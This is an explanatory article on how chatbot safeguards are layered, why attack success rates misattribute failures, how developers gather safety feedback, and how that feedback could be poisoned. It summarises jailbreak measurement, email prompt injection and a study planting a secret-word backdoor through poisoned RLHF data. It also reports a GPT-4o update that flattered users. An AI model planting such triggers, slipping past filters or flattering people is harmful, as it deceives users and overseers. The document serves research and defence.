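# Misconceptions about how chatbot safety is built, and their effect on attack research

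## The parts of a chatbot's safety, and what a successful attack shows

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece, with other software around it. Its developers want it to help with most requests but withhold a few kinds of help, such as instructions for making a weapon or breaking into a bank's computers. To do this, they use several safeguards, which are parts of the system meant to prevent harmful output. They train the model to decline such requests, give it standing written instructions, run separate programs that check requests and answers, and watch accounts for signs of abuse.

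Researchers attack these safeguards to learn how well they work. In a typical attack paper, they describe a way of rewording harmful requests, try it on several chatbots and count the harmful answers. Often they also name the safeguard that failed, but the count alone does not support that claim. Misattribution means naming a safeguard as defeated when the test does not show that it was present or that it failed.

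Many of these misconceptions start with the word "model". Strictly, the model is the trained network, a very large file of numbers called weights. People use a deployed system, which combines the model with written instructions, filters and monitoring. One model can be part of several deployed systems. In June 2026 Anthropic, Claude's developer, released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 for the public and as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cybersecurity defenders. An attack that works on Mythos 5 may fail on Fable 5, even though the weights are the same.

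### One request on its way through the system

Suppose a user asks for help growing a dangerous virus and presents the request as research for a novel.

An input filter may check the message before the model processes it. A filter, or safety classifier, is a separate program or model that checks requests or answers and can block them. Developers train it separately from the chatbot, on examples of harmful and harmless text, and can replace it after release without changing the chatbot. For instance, Anthropic retuned Fable 5's biology filter after launch, and it now blocks far fewer harmless requests.

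What the user sees at this point depends on the product. Fable 5 launched with a fallback in which a less capable model answers the blocked request and the user gets a notice. Programmers who reach the model through the API, the interface for other software, have to switch the fallback on. Without it, they receive a normal response that contains no text and has the label "refusal", according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*.

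Filters do not cover every subject equally. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on one of its most capable models, describes a fast classifier that looks for biology and chemistry as one subject area and cybersecurity as another. It covers the virus request but not a request for a bullying message. So a paper that reports a single figure for ten kinds of harm may be combining requests that met quite different safeguards.

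If the message gets through, the model receives it together with the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. The system prompt does not change the model's weights. A developer can rewrite it in an afternoon, and some do so often. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, tracks Anthropic's published prompts and found two revisions for Claude Opus 4 under an unchanged version number. The prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a new paragraph against giving guidance on making illegal drugs. When such an instruction leads the model to refuse, it declines in its usual voice, and nothing on the screen shows the user whether the system prompt or training caused the refusal.

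Whether the system prompt was present depends on how the request was sent. Anthropic's *System prompts* covers the company's apps, and its updates do not apply to the API. Even for the apps, Anthropic publishes only one version, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a rule, its reply attributed the rule to further blocks of instructions that depend on which features are on. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but the rule it described did not appear on Anthropic's page. A researcher who reports on "Claude's system prompt" after testing through the API may have tested Claude without one.

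The next part is the trained refusal, which the model itself writes because of its training. Developers build in this tendency before release, and changing it requires more training. In response to the virus request, the model might politely decline in a sentence or two, or it might give a partial answer. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give what it calls safe completions. This training is based on whether the answer is safe, and no longer on a yes-or-no judgment of the user's intent. GPT-5 could then give the would-be novelist a general description of laboratory work without the usable detail. Anyone counting refusals first has to decide whether such an answer is one.

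An output filter may check the answer as the model writes it or once it is complete. For some higher-risk uses of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI runs classifiers on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network. If the classifiers detect signs that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen while a separate check decides whether to resume it or stop it for good. Claude's filters can also act partway through an answer. With fallback on and text arriving live, a second model continues from the first one's unfinished text. If the programmer has asked for the whole answer at once, Anthropic discards the unfinished text, and the result looks like a block that came before the model wrote anything. The billing record still lists the discarded output.

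Account monitoring comes last and takes longest. OpenAI can send an account that crosses a risk threshold to deeper automated review, and sometimes to a human reviewer. The company may then watch the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, cut off advanced biology or cybersecurity help, or ban the user. Anthropic keeps traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. None of this is visible when the chatbot answers, and an experimenter who sends 400 prompts in an afternoon and counts the replies has finished before this safeguard begins.

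In a chat window, it is hard to tell which part of a chatbot's safety system blocked a request. Fable 5's filters deliberately block some harmless requests as a precaution, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that users experience this as the model refusing. Programmers get slightly more information. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that a filter's block and the model's own refusal are distinct events that are both labelled "refusal". A further field can name the filter responsible, but it is sometimes empty. When OpenAI hired four outside firms to attack GPT-6 Astra, it told them which stage had blocked each attempt, and it describes this feedback as more than ordinary product access provides.

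### How training produces a refusal

After its first round of training, on an enormous body of text, a model only continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce five more questions. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to answer. Developers collect example conversations that contain the replies they want and train the model to make those replies more probable. The model is still learning to predict text, but from a much smaller and more carefully chosen set. Some of the examples pair a harmful request with a refusal, and from these the model learns what a refusal looks like and roughly when to give one. The method's weakness is that it uses only good examples, so it has no direct way to mark one passable answer as worse than another.

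Preference training supplies that comparison. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the raters are people. Developers usually train a second network, the reward model, on thousands of these choices so that it can give any answer a numerical score r. They usually assume that raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a 2-point lead for A gives about 88%. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version. Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot directly from the pairs. If raters reliably prefer a refusal to a recipe for a weapon, refusing becomes the more likely response. But the model learns a tendency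 to refuse rather than a rule it looks up, and that tendency can fail to cover a request unlike anything in training.

AI feedback replaces human judgements with those of another model, which usually works from written rules. The judging model receives a request, two candidate answers and a rule, such as one against helping with biological weapons, and picks the answer that better follows the rule. The later training steps can stay exactly the same, including the formula for the scores. AI feedback is cheaper and faster than human feedback. A model can judge a million pairs of answers overnight, and can judge them all again if the developer changes a rule. Developers' own documents are the place to check whose judgements were used to train a particular product. The distinction makes a small difference when reading attack papers, because RLHF is only one kind of preference training, and an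 attack on a chatbot that learned from AI feedback is not, strictly, evidence about RLHF.

Before its public release, a model goes through several of these procedures and usually others. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added adversarial training, in which an attacking model writes jailbreaks and the chatbot is trained to refuse them. A chatbot's refusal, or its failure to refuse, doesn't show which procedure was responsible.

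### What an attack experiment measures

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what access they have, what they want and which safeguards they face. In its work on biological risk, for example, OpenAI considers a novice seeking a known pathogen at one level of danger and an expert seeking a new one at a higher level. It expects the attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about one answer that slips past one safeguard and relies on refusals, blocks and bans together to wear the attacker down. The same slip would matter much more if the attacker needed only a single line of working code.

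A jailbreak is an input that gets a chatbot to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Developers differ on which safeguards the word covers. OpenAI, in its tests of GPT-6 Astra, defines jailbreaks as prompts designed to get around the model's refusal training. Anthropic defines them as unusual ways of prompting that bypass a model's safeguards in general, including its filters. The claim "we jailbroke the chatbot" can therefore be true under one definition and unproven under the other.

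The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a judge, usually another language model, counts as having produced harmful output. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual calculation: run each prompt through the model, have the judge compare the answer with the harmful goal, and divide the number of successes by the number of goals. This calculation doesn't include any filters. The paper proposes a stricter test for deployed systems, in which a jailbreak succeeds only if the prompt passes the input filter, the answer passes the output filter, and the judge still finds the answer harmful.

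The number of attempts also matters. In some of OpenAI's tests, the model passes only if it stays safe in every one of several attempts. If each attempt had an independent 9% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 61% of the time.

### Why one success rate cannot name the part that failed

Leave the system prompt and the account monitoring aside for a moment, and count the system prompt's influence as part of the model's behaviour. A harmful request then has three places to fail, and the success rate is a product:

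success rate = (share of prompts that pass the input filter) × (share of those that the model answers harmfully) × (share of those answers that pass the output filter)

Each share applies only to what survived the step before it. With that understood the formula is exact, and it needs no assumption that the parts act independently. The difficulty is that an outside test usually delivers the left-hand side and none of the three numbers on the right. Here are two invented systems with the same result:

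| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that pass the input filter | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Of those, share that the model answers harmfully | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Of those answers, share that pass the output filter | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attack success rate | 9% | 9% |
| Success rate without filters, if compliance stayed the same | 20% | 60% |

System A has a fairly robust model behind a lax input filter, while System B has a weak model behind a strict one. If the assumption in the last row holds, a paper that reported 9% for each and concluded that their safety training was equally good would be wrong by a factor of three.

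That assumption may well be wrong. The 60% in System B describes only the prompts that the model received. Out of every 100 prompts, the filter let 30 through, and the model answered 18 of them harmfully. Nobody knows what it would have done with the other 70. They might have been crude requests that the model would also have recognized and refused, in which case the unfiltered rate would be 18%. But the rate could reach 88% if they used the bizarre phrasing that some attacks rely on, which is easy for a filter to spot but very effective on the model. The same reasoning puts System A, which also produced 18 harmful answers, somewhere between 18% and 28%. The ranges overlap, so even someone who knew all three shares couldn't be sure that System B has the weaker model. Finding out requires running the prompts again with the filters off.

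Attackers who know about a filter will also disguise their requests, which can make the attack less effective. Xin and colleagues found that some of the more advanced attacks got past detection but did worse overall. Developers can respond to attackers in turn. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, stricter refusal setting, which the company applies to accounts it assesses as higher risk. A researcher whose account is in that group is testing a more cautious system than ordinary users get.

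Measuring each filter separately and multiplying the results is also a mistake, because the parts share blind spots, and a disguise that gets past one check tends to get past another. In one test, Xin and colleagues attacked Mistral-7B, a small open model, with a method called AutoDAN and ran OpenAI's moderation filter over both prompts and answers. The filter missed 51% of the prompts and 53% of the answers. If those misses were unrelated, 27% of the cases would have escaped both checks, but 37% did. The filter missed about 73% of the answers to prompts it had already missed, and only about 33% of the answers to prompts it had caught. OpenAI evidently has this problem in mind with GPT-6 Astra, since it trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards".

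The formula does not apply to a system with a fallback, because a second model answers the blocked prompts. Suppose System B passed its 70 blocked prompts to an older model with no filter behind it, and that model answered one in ten of them harmfully. That would add 7 points, raising the success rate from 9% to 16%, and nearly half of the successes would come from a model that the experimenter did not mean to test. Bricken and colleagues warn programmers that records based on the model requested are wrong whenever a fallback has answered. After one fallback, Anthropic's system can send later turns of the same conversation straight to the second model, and those turns lack the usual marker of a handover.

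If even one harmful answer reaches the user of a deployed system, every safeguard that was switched on let that exchange through. That success alone doesn't show which safeguards were on or how much each one normally stops.

### Accidental harm, deliberate harm and the rest of the product

Some people think researchers throughout the literature expect too much of the model. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar argue this most directly in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, written when Google's chatbot was still called Bard. By model alignment they mean techniques that shape the model's own behaviour, chiefly RLHF, but also supervised fine-tuning and prompt writing. They exclude filters that use another model.

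Their first claim is that alignment has done its main job. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, could write homework essays, but it would produce bigoted text in response to innocent prompts, and no company could have released it to the general public. RLHF largely fixed that. A user can still get vile text out of an aligned chatbot, but it takes effort. They think it is silly to blame the developer for an insult that the user worked to obtain.

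They add that alignment was never going to stop determined attackers. A government can train its own model. A scammer with a small budget can pay someone to remove the alignment from an open model by further training, or can download a model whose alignment has already been removed. The defences that matter against such people are in the social networks and software they attack.

That leaves casual wrongdoers, such as a teenager who wants fifty abusive messages in fifty different voices. They use chatbot products, which have defences that a bare model lacks. Some published attacks require changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, but most chatbots do not let users change it. Others use a string of apparent nonsense, which a company can search for in its logs. None of these defences is reliable on its own, but Narayanan and colleagues do not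 think any of them has to be. They compare them to content moderation on social media, where a single failure seldom does much harm. They make an exception for chatbots with access to private data. An attacker can hide instructions in an email that such a chatbot will process (prompt injection), and one failure can expose someone's files, so they think it is a bad idea to treat alignment as the main defence.

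The essay's point about products still holds. It is close to how Anthropic and OpenAI now describe their own systems, and it explains why readers can learn little about a chat product from a result on a bare model. The point about determined attackers holds up less well, because it assumes that they can get what they need from some other model. That remains plausible for spam and simple fraud, but much less so for what a model like GPT-6 Astra can do. In OpenAI's assessment, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Few models have that ability, so their safeguards matter more than the essay suggests.

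Training has also become harder to defeat than there was reason to expect when the essay was written. On one fixed set of adversarial biology prompts, the bare GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and the bare GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. Part of that gap exists because the attacking models wrote the prompts to beat earlier GPT models. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so memorised attacks are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

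### "Harm is harm"

A security researcher might object that it doesn't matter which part of a chatbot's safety failed. Once the chatbot has given out harmful instructions, neither the victim nor the attacker cares whether the filter or the model was at fault. On this view, an attack paper only needs to show that harmful text came out, and how it labels the defeated safeguard is a detail.

This is right for measuring risk. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks takes a similar approach. It scores how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to use and how easily someone could find it. None of the four scores depends on which safeguard failed. In one of the company's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. This would have been serious in December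 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects it.

The argument does require that the harm come from the system the conclusion is about. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of those prompts, so about 94% succeeded against the model alone. That figure would be badly wrong as a measure of the public's risk from ChatGPT, because OpenAI ran the test, as it discloses, without the filters it uses in production.

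A count of harmful answers is not enough to explain a failure. To show that preference training does not generalise to disguised requests, researchers have to separate its effect from the effects of the system's other parts. Until they do, the 9% from System A or System B is not evidence for that claim.

Recommending a repair is harder still. Because the shares multiply, halving any one of them halves the success rate, so it makes sense to start with the share that is easiest to halve. Rewriting a system prompt takes hours, while retraining the model is a much larger job and can change its behaviour elsewhere. After a reported bypass of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new filter in about two weeks, and accepted that it would block more harmless coding requests. Reviewers using the severity scale may raise a score if a jailbreak has no near-term fix, which they can hardly judge without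 knowing what failed. Whom a repair protects also depends on where it is made. A new filter on a company's servers has no effect on a copy of an open model on someone's own computer, where the trained refusal is often the only safeguard.

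## Developers' documents on who gives the feedback

A researcher who blames RLHF for a harmful answer is making a claim about how a company trained its model, part of which anyone can check. Since 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic have published papers and system cards about their training, and these contradict four common beliefs: that users teach a chatbot as they talk to it, that human raters judge every answer, that safety training consists only of RLHF, and that low-paid workers in Kenya did the RLHF. Each is partly true, which is probably why people still repeat them.

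### InstructGPT and its contractors

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the family of OpenAI models that came before ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Applicants took a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they could spot harmful text. Most of the contractors spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia.

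The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, which the team used for supervised fine-tuning. They also ranked four to nine of the model's answers to a prompt from best to worst. Ranking saves time, because nine answers in order give 36 pairwise comparisons. The team used the rankings, which covered about 33,000 prompts, to train a reward model. The contractors wrote some of the prompts, but most came from OpenAI's customers, who typed them into a test page with a notice that OpenAI could train on their data. Customers therefore shaped InstructGPT mainly by supplying prompts for its training, and they did not rank any answers.

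In the last stage, the model answered another 31,000 prompts, all from customers and none with human labels, and the reward model scored the answers. People had judged only a sample of answers, and a network that had learned to imitate them judged the rest, so the idea that human raters judge every answer was wrong even for InstructGPT. About 70% of the time, the reward model correctly predicted the choices of contractors whose labels it had not been trained on. That was close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with each other, about 73%.

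Ouyang and colleagues used the reward model to produce scores during training, so a user who gets a harmful answer from the finished chatbot has not bypassed it. The reward model is easy to mistake for a filter, and *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) calls it a "censor" model that guides text generation, which sounds like a program between the chatbot and the user.

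Ouyang and colleagues did not train InstructGPT to refuse harmful requests and left that to later work. During training, the contractors put helpfulness first, even when the user wanted something harmful. They put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues call the models' compliance with harmful requests perhaps their greatest limitation. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. InstructGPT therefore doesn't show that RLHF taught chatbots to refuse. RLHF made these models more obedient, because the raters rewarded doing what the user asked.

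### When crowdworkers judged harm

Anthropic did use human ratings to teach refusals. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recruited workers in the United States through MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and others through Upwork. A worker chatted with the model, saw two possible replies at each turn and picked one. For helpfulness, workers asked for ordinary assistance and chose the better reply. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into something harmful, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, which is known as red-teaming. They then chose the more harmful reply, so that the conversation would keep getting worse. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

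They collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. The labels were noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The claim that safety training is only RLHF fits this study fairly well. The team skipped the usual supervised fine-tuning, except for a step that trained the model to act as if a long instructive prompt were always present. But the study also gave Anthropic a reason to change its approach. The workers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused controversial questions. After one objectionable message, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation.

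### When a model judges harm

Eight months later Anthropic published a method in which people no longer judged harm. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started with an assistant trained with human feedback only to be helpful, so it would explain how to get into a neighbour's wifi. They gave it harmful requests that crowdworkers had written for earlier red-teaming. After each answer, they asked it to criticise the answer according to a principle drawn at random from a short list, then rewrite it, and they repeated this several times. They then fine-tuned a model on the final rewrites.

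The second stage used AI feedback, in which another model chose between pairs of answers according to a principle. The researchers combined these choices with human choices about helpfulness to train a single preference model (their name for a reward model). Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels for harm.

Constitutional AI includes RLHF, although people often contrast the two. People wrote its roughly ten principles and the red-team prompts, and they also judged helpfulness. Harm was the only part for which Bai and colleagues used no human labels, and it is the part that a jailbreak tests.

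OpenAI moved in a similar direction for a somewhat different reason. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) found that human raters fill gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions. In one experiment, some raters favoured replies about self-harm that gave an American hotline number, which is no use to people in other countries. A broad principle given to a judging model, such as preferring the less harmful answer, has the same weakness because it doesn't specify what counts as harmful.

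Their solution was to break the policy into small statements that are either true or false of an answer: it contains a short apology, it criticises the user, it provides at least part of what the user asked for. A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true. Each probability gets a weight, and the sum joins the score from an ordinary reward model:

total reward = helpfulness score + Σ (weight × probability that the statement is true)

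The helpfulness score comes from people, who ranked answers on helpfulness alone and saw no unsafe requests. In an invented example, a user asks for help with a burglary. A full answer might score 3 for helpfulness and a refusal 1, so helpfulness alone would train the model to assist. Suppose the rules add 2 for refusing, subtract 3 for complying and subtract 1 for criticising the user, and the grader assigns 100% probability to its judgments. The full answer then scores 0, a refusal with a lecture 2 and a polite refusal 3, which reverses the ranking based on human feedback.

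The researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand and used them to improve the grader's instructions. The largest grader judged the statements correctly about 94% of the time, and the smallest about 44%. On a score that combines safety with usefulness, the method reached 97.1, against 91.7 for a version trained on human safety labels. The two were about equally safe, but the one trained on human labels refused more harmless requests.

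OpenAI taught the safety rules themselves to its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Earlier methods used written policies to produce labels and gave the model only the labels. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI put the relevant rules into the system prompt, had a model reason about them and answer, then deleted the system prompt and fine-tuned the model on what remained. Reinforcement learning followed, using a reward model that had access to the policies, and neither stage required people to write or label the answers.

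A model trained with this procedure can reason about "the policy" in a conversation that contains no policy. An attacker who reads that reasoning could easily conclude that the rule came from a hidden system prompt, when the model had learned it in training months earlier.

| Published method | Who or what judged answers to harmful requests in training | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Contractors, with helpfulness first | Example answers, rankings and prompts |
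| Anthropic's crowdworker study | Crowdworkers | Prompts and choices between replies |
| Constitutional AI | A model with written principles | Principles, red-team prompts and helpfulness choices |
| Rule-based rewards | A grader model with detailed rules | Rules, 518 labelled answers and helpfulness rankings |
| Deliberative alignment | A reward model with access to the policies | Safety policies |

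### What users contribute

Talking to a chatbot does not change its weights. A chat product may save details about a user and insert them into later conversations. This looks like learning, but it only changes the text the model receives. The weights change when the developer runs another round of training and releases the result.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these rounds for GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had released five major updates in about a year. For each one, it repeated the later stages of training, ran evaluations, asked staff to try the updated model and tested it on a small share of users. Supervised fine-tuning used ideal answers written by people or existing models. Reinforcement learning then used several reward signals for whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, followed the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description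 of how its models should behave) and pleased users.

The idea that users train the chatbot is partly true because of that last signal. In the update of April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to weaken its main reward signal, and that user ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably made things worse. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback more generally as part of how it teaches models to apply the Model Spec.

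Changing a model takes much longer than a conversation, as OpenAI's repair of the update shows. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday it had seen enough complaints and internal signals to act, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Users could not have fixed the model during their chats by clicking feedback buttons.

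Chats can also become training data. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude 4 lists data from users who had opted in among the model's training sources. This is not live learning. Giving a developer text to train on also differs from judging an answer, and the difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to corrupt the feedback. InstructGPT's customers supplied prompts, and contractors ranked the answers, whereas a ChatGPT user who presses thumbs-down supplies both a prompt and a verdict.

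### The labelling work in Kenya

In January 2023, TIME reported that OpenAI had relied on workers in Kenya, employed by the outsourcing company Sama, to make ChatGPT less toxic. They read and labelled graphic descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder, torture and self-harm. According to BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023), the lowest-paid workers took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour.

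TIME's investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, describes workers labeling text to train a toxicity detector, although people often retell it as the story of how RLHF works. OpenAI was copying social media companies, which had already built programs to detect hate speech. The method was to collect examples of toxic text, have people label them, and train a detector on the labels. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to TIME that the Sama staff had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, and that the tool eventually became part of ChatGPT. In the terms of the first section, they were helping to build a filter. They sorted passages by type of harm, whereas a rater in RLHF compares a chatbot's answers to the same request.

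People who label text for a detector can still influence a chatbot's training indirectly, by affecting which requests it sees. Mu and colleagues used a detector of unsafe text to find and sort the requests on which their chatbot practised, about 6,700 conversations in all. The labellers would not be deciding which answers the chatbot learns to prefer, and TIME's findings about the detector are not evidence that the Sama workers made those decisions.

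The work is still grim and poorly paid. But if a filter misses a type of abuse because its labelled examples were poor, the chatbot's preference training may be fine.

### Who could poison the feedback

An attacker who can influence the ratings could build a weakness into the model before its release. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested this with an attacker who works as an annotator, writes harmful prompts that contain a secret word, and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. If the attack succeeds, the finished model behaves normally until someone adds the secret word to a request.

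They simulated this by altering Anthropic's public red-teaming data and training versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on the altered data. Changing just 0.5% of the conversations, or 212 of them, was enough to corrupt the smaller reward model. When the secret word was present, it scored the safer answer higher about 43% of the time, down from 73%. Its accuracy did not drop without the word, so a normal test would not have detected the corruption.

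The chatbot was much harder to corrupt. The hidden weakness appeared only when the attacker controlled at least 5% of the data, roughly 2,100 conversations. This is partly because the annotator has no influence once the reward model exists. During reinforcement learning the chatbot writes its own answers, and it learns the harmful behavior only if it writes harmful answers that score highly often enough. An attacker needed only 3% when targeting a single topic such as murder. 3% also worked, with a weaker effect, if the developer ran reinforcement learning over the data twice. Rando and Tramèr think 5% might be impractical in reality. They also assume that nobody checks the labels and that the developer uses the same prompts for the reward model and for reinforcement learning.

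So the attacker must be able to write prompts and rank the answers, and must do so for a decent share of the data. Whether anyone can do both depends on whose feedback the developer uses.

In Anthropic's 2022 study, the same worker wrote the prompts and ranked the answers. Early in the project, Bai and colleagues found that roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data, an average of 4% each. A typical member of this group produced enough data to have corrupted the reward model many times over, and two together would have passed the 5% mark. The 4% is a rough guide because it includes helpfulness data, and someone who mostly did red-teaming would have produced a larger share of the red-teaming data. Anthropic did not filter workers by the quality of their labels, but it did read the dialogues of its most prolific workers to see how sophisticated and varied they were. A reader would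 have had a fair chance of noticing the same strange word across many conversations. Rando and Tramèr point to a simple defence, which is to have one person write the prompt and another rank the answers.

OpenAI divided the powers in this way for InstructGPT, though apparently not to prevent poisoning. The prompts for reinforcement learning came only from customers, who could not rank anything, and OpenAI capped each customer account at 200 prompts. The 40 contractors averaged 2.5% of the labelling each, and usually only one person labelled a given comparison, which could have helped an attacker. An attack was possible, but it would have taken much more than one dishonest annotator. Getting a secret word into 5% of the 31,000 prompts would have required at least eight customer accounts, along with contractors willing to reward harmful answers whenever the word appeared.

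Thumbs-up data lets the same person write the prompt and rate the answer, and anyone with an account can do both. Rando and Tramèr themselves worry about developers that automatically learn from millions of untrusted users. The obstacle is the number of ratings an attacker would need. If a developer trained on ten million ratings (an invented figure), poisoning 5% of them would take 500,000, and the developer would have to overlook a flood of similar ratings. User ratings were also only one of several reward signals for GPT-4o. The sycophancy episode is good evidence that ordinary people's honest ratings can shift a chatbot's manner, but planting a secret trigger takes much more precision, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that user ratings could do it.

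If a model judges harm, an attacker cannot bribe an annotator to mislabel it. An outsider who wrote red-team prompts for Constitutional AI could still add a secret word, but the judging model would go on choosing the less harmful answer unless the word somehow affected it too. The attacker would have to change the principles, tamper with the judge or corrupt its training data. Such an attacker would be an employee, an intruder or a supplier, and a security team would look for them in different places from a bribed annotator. Human ratings of helpfulness are still open to attack, but less so, because a poisoned harmful prompt is easier to spot there. It blends into red-teaming data, which is full of harmful prompts by design, but would stand out in the helpfulness data of Mu and colleagues, which contained no unsafe requests.

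The 5% threshold does not carry over to that case. Rando and Tramèr measured what happens when a person mislabels answers. They did not try to corrupt a judging model, which might take far less data or far more. Their result is a good warning about one way of collecting feedback. Someone who believes that all safety training is RLHF and that users do the rating will take it as evidence that any member of the public could plant a secret word in Claude or ChatGPT, but it does not support that conclusion.

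### What developers leave out

Applying any of this to a current product requires knowing how the developer trained it, and recent documents contain less about that than the old research papers do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, but its section on training data and process takes up less than one page. The section lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated. According to the section, after the first round of training, Anthropic trained the model further to match the values in Claude's constitution, the company's written account of how Claude should behave.

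A short passage on crowd workers adds that they help through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". People were therefore still choosing between answers for Anthropic in September 2026, so it would be wrong to describe Claude as a product of AI feedback alone. The passage does not state how many workers there are, what share of the comparisons they make, or whether they judge harm or only helpfulness, all of which a poisoning estimate needs. The section does not mention users either. "Private datasets" could include chats from people who opted in, as the Claude 4 card disclosed, or it could mean something else. The model is no longer the newest, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor that November.

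The wording of these documents can also mislead. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having "more permissive safeguards" than Fable 5.1, and in another as having none. The two models share the same weights, and Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, so its trained refusals were still working. "No safeguards" here seems to mean that Anthropic had removed the extra blocks on biology and cybersecurity. The same card also uses the phrase for something different, a "helpful-only" version made for testing. A researcher who quoted either line out of context could make the kind of error this literature is prone to and cite the developer as support.

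OpenAI publishes more about the behaviour it wants. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. In October 2026 the company reorganised the Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. But a developer could train towards the same values with contractors, users' clicks, a grader model or all three. OpenAI's account of what went wrong with GPT-4o named several reward signals but not their weights, even though the company blamed a shift in those weights.

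Companies have reasons not to disclose this information. Details of training are valuable to competitors, and a precise account of who rates what would also help anyone who wanted to poison the ratings. The published methods therefore show outsiders what a company had tried at a particular date, often on a research model. That is enough to refute the claim that safety training always uses human raters, but not to establish whether a contractor's or a model's judgement taught Fable 5.1 to refuse a particular request.

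## How attack papers describe what they bypass, and how often they identify what they tested

Jailbreak researchers usually state near the start of a paper what their attack bypasses. Some name a training method, most often RLHF, while others write "safety alignment", "guardrails" or "safeguards". Developers' documents can show which training methods a company has used, but not whether an attack defeated one of them. To judge that, a reader needs to know which model the researchers tested, whether they reached it through an API, a website or a download, and which safeguards applied to that form of access. Many papers don't include enough of this information for anyone to check the claim.

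### Naming the safeguard

Broad wording is the safest. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes jailbreaks as bypassing the target model's "safety-aligned behavior", which makes no claim about how the model learned to behave that way. The paper also has an exact definition. Let f_θ stand for a model with weights θ, x for a plain harmful request and x′ for a reworded version of it. The rewording succeeds as an attack if

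f_θ(x′) is unsafe and f_θ(x) is safe

The second condition matters as much as the first. A model that answers every harmful request has no refusal to bypass, so no rewording can jailbreak it.

Suppose a chat product responds safely to a plain request but gives an unsafe answer when the request is reworded. The unsafe answer shows that the model complied with the reworded request, unless a fallback model wrote it. The safe response shows much less, because an input filter may have blocked the plain request before the model processed it. Without the filter, the model might have answered the plain request too, in which case the rewording fooled the filter and there was no trained refusal to defeat. Researchers who test only the whole product and report a bypass of "safety alignment" are assuming that the model itself would have refused the plain request.

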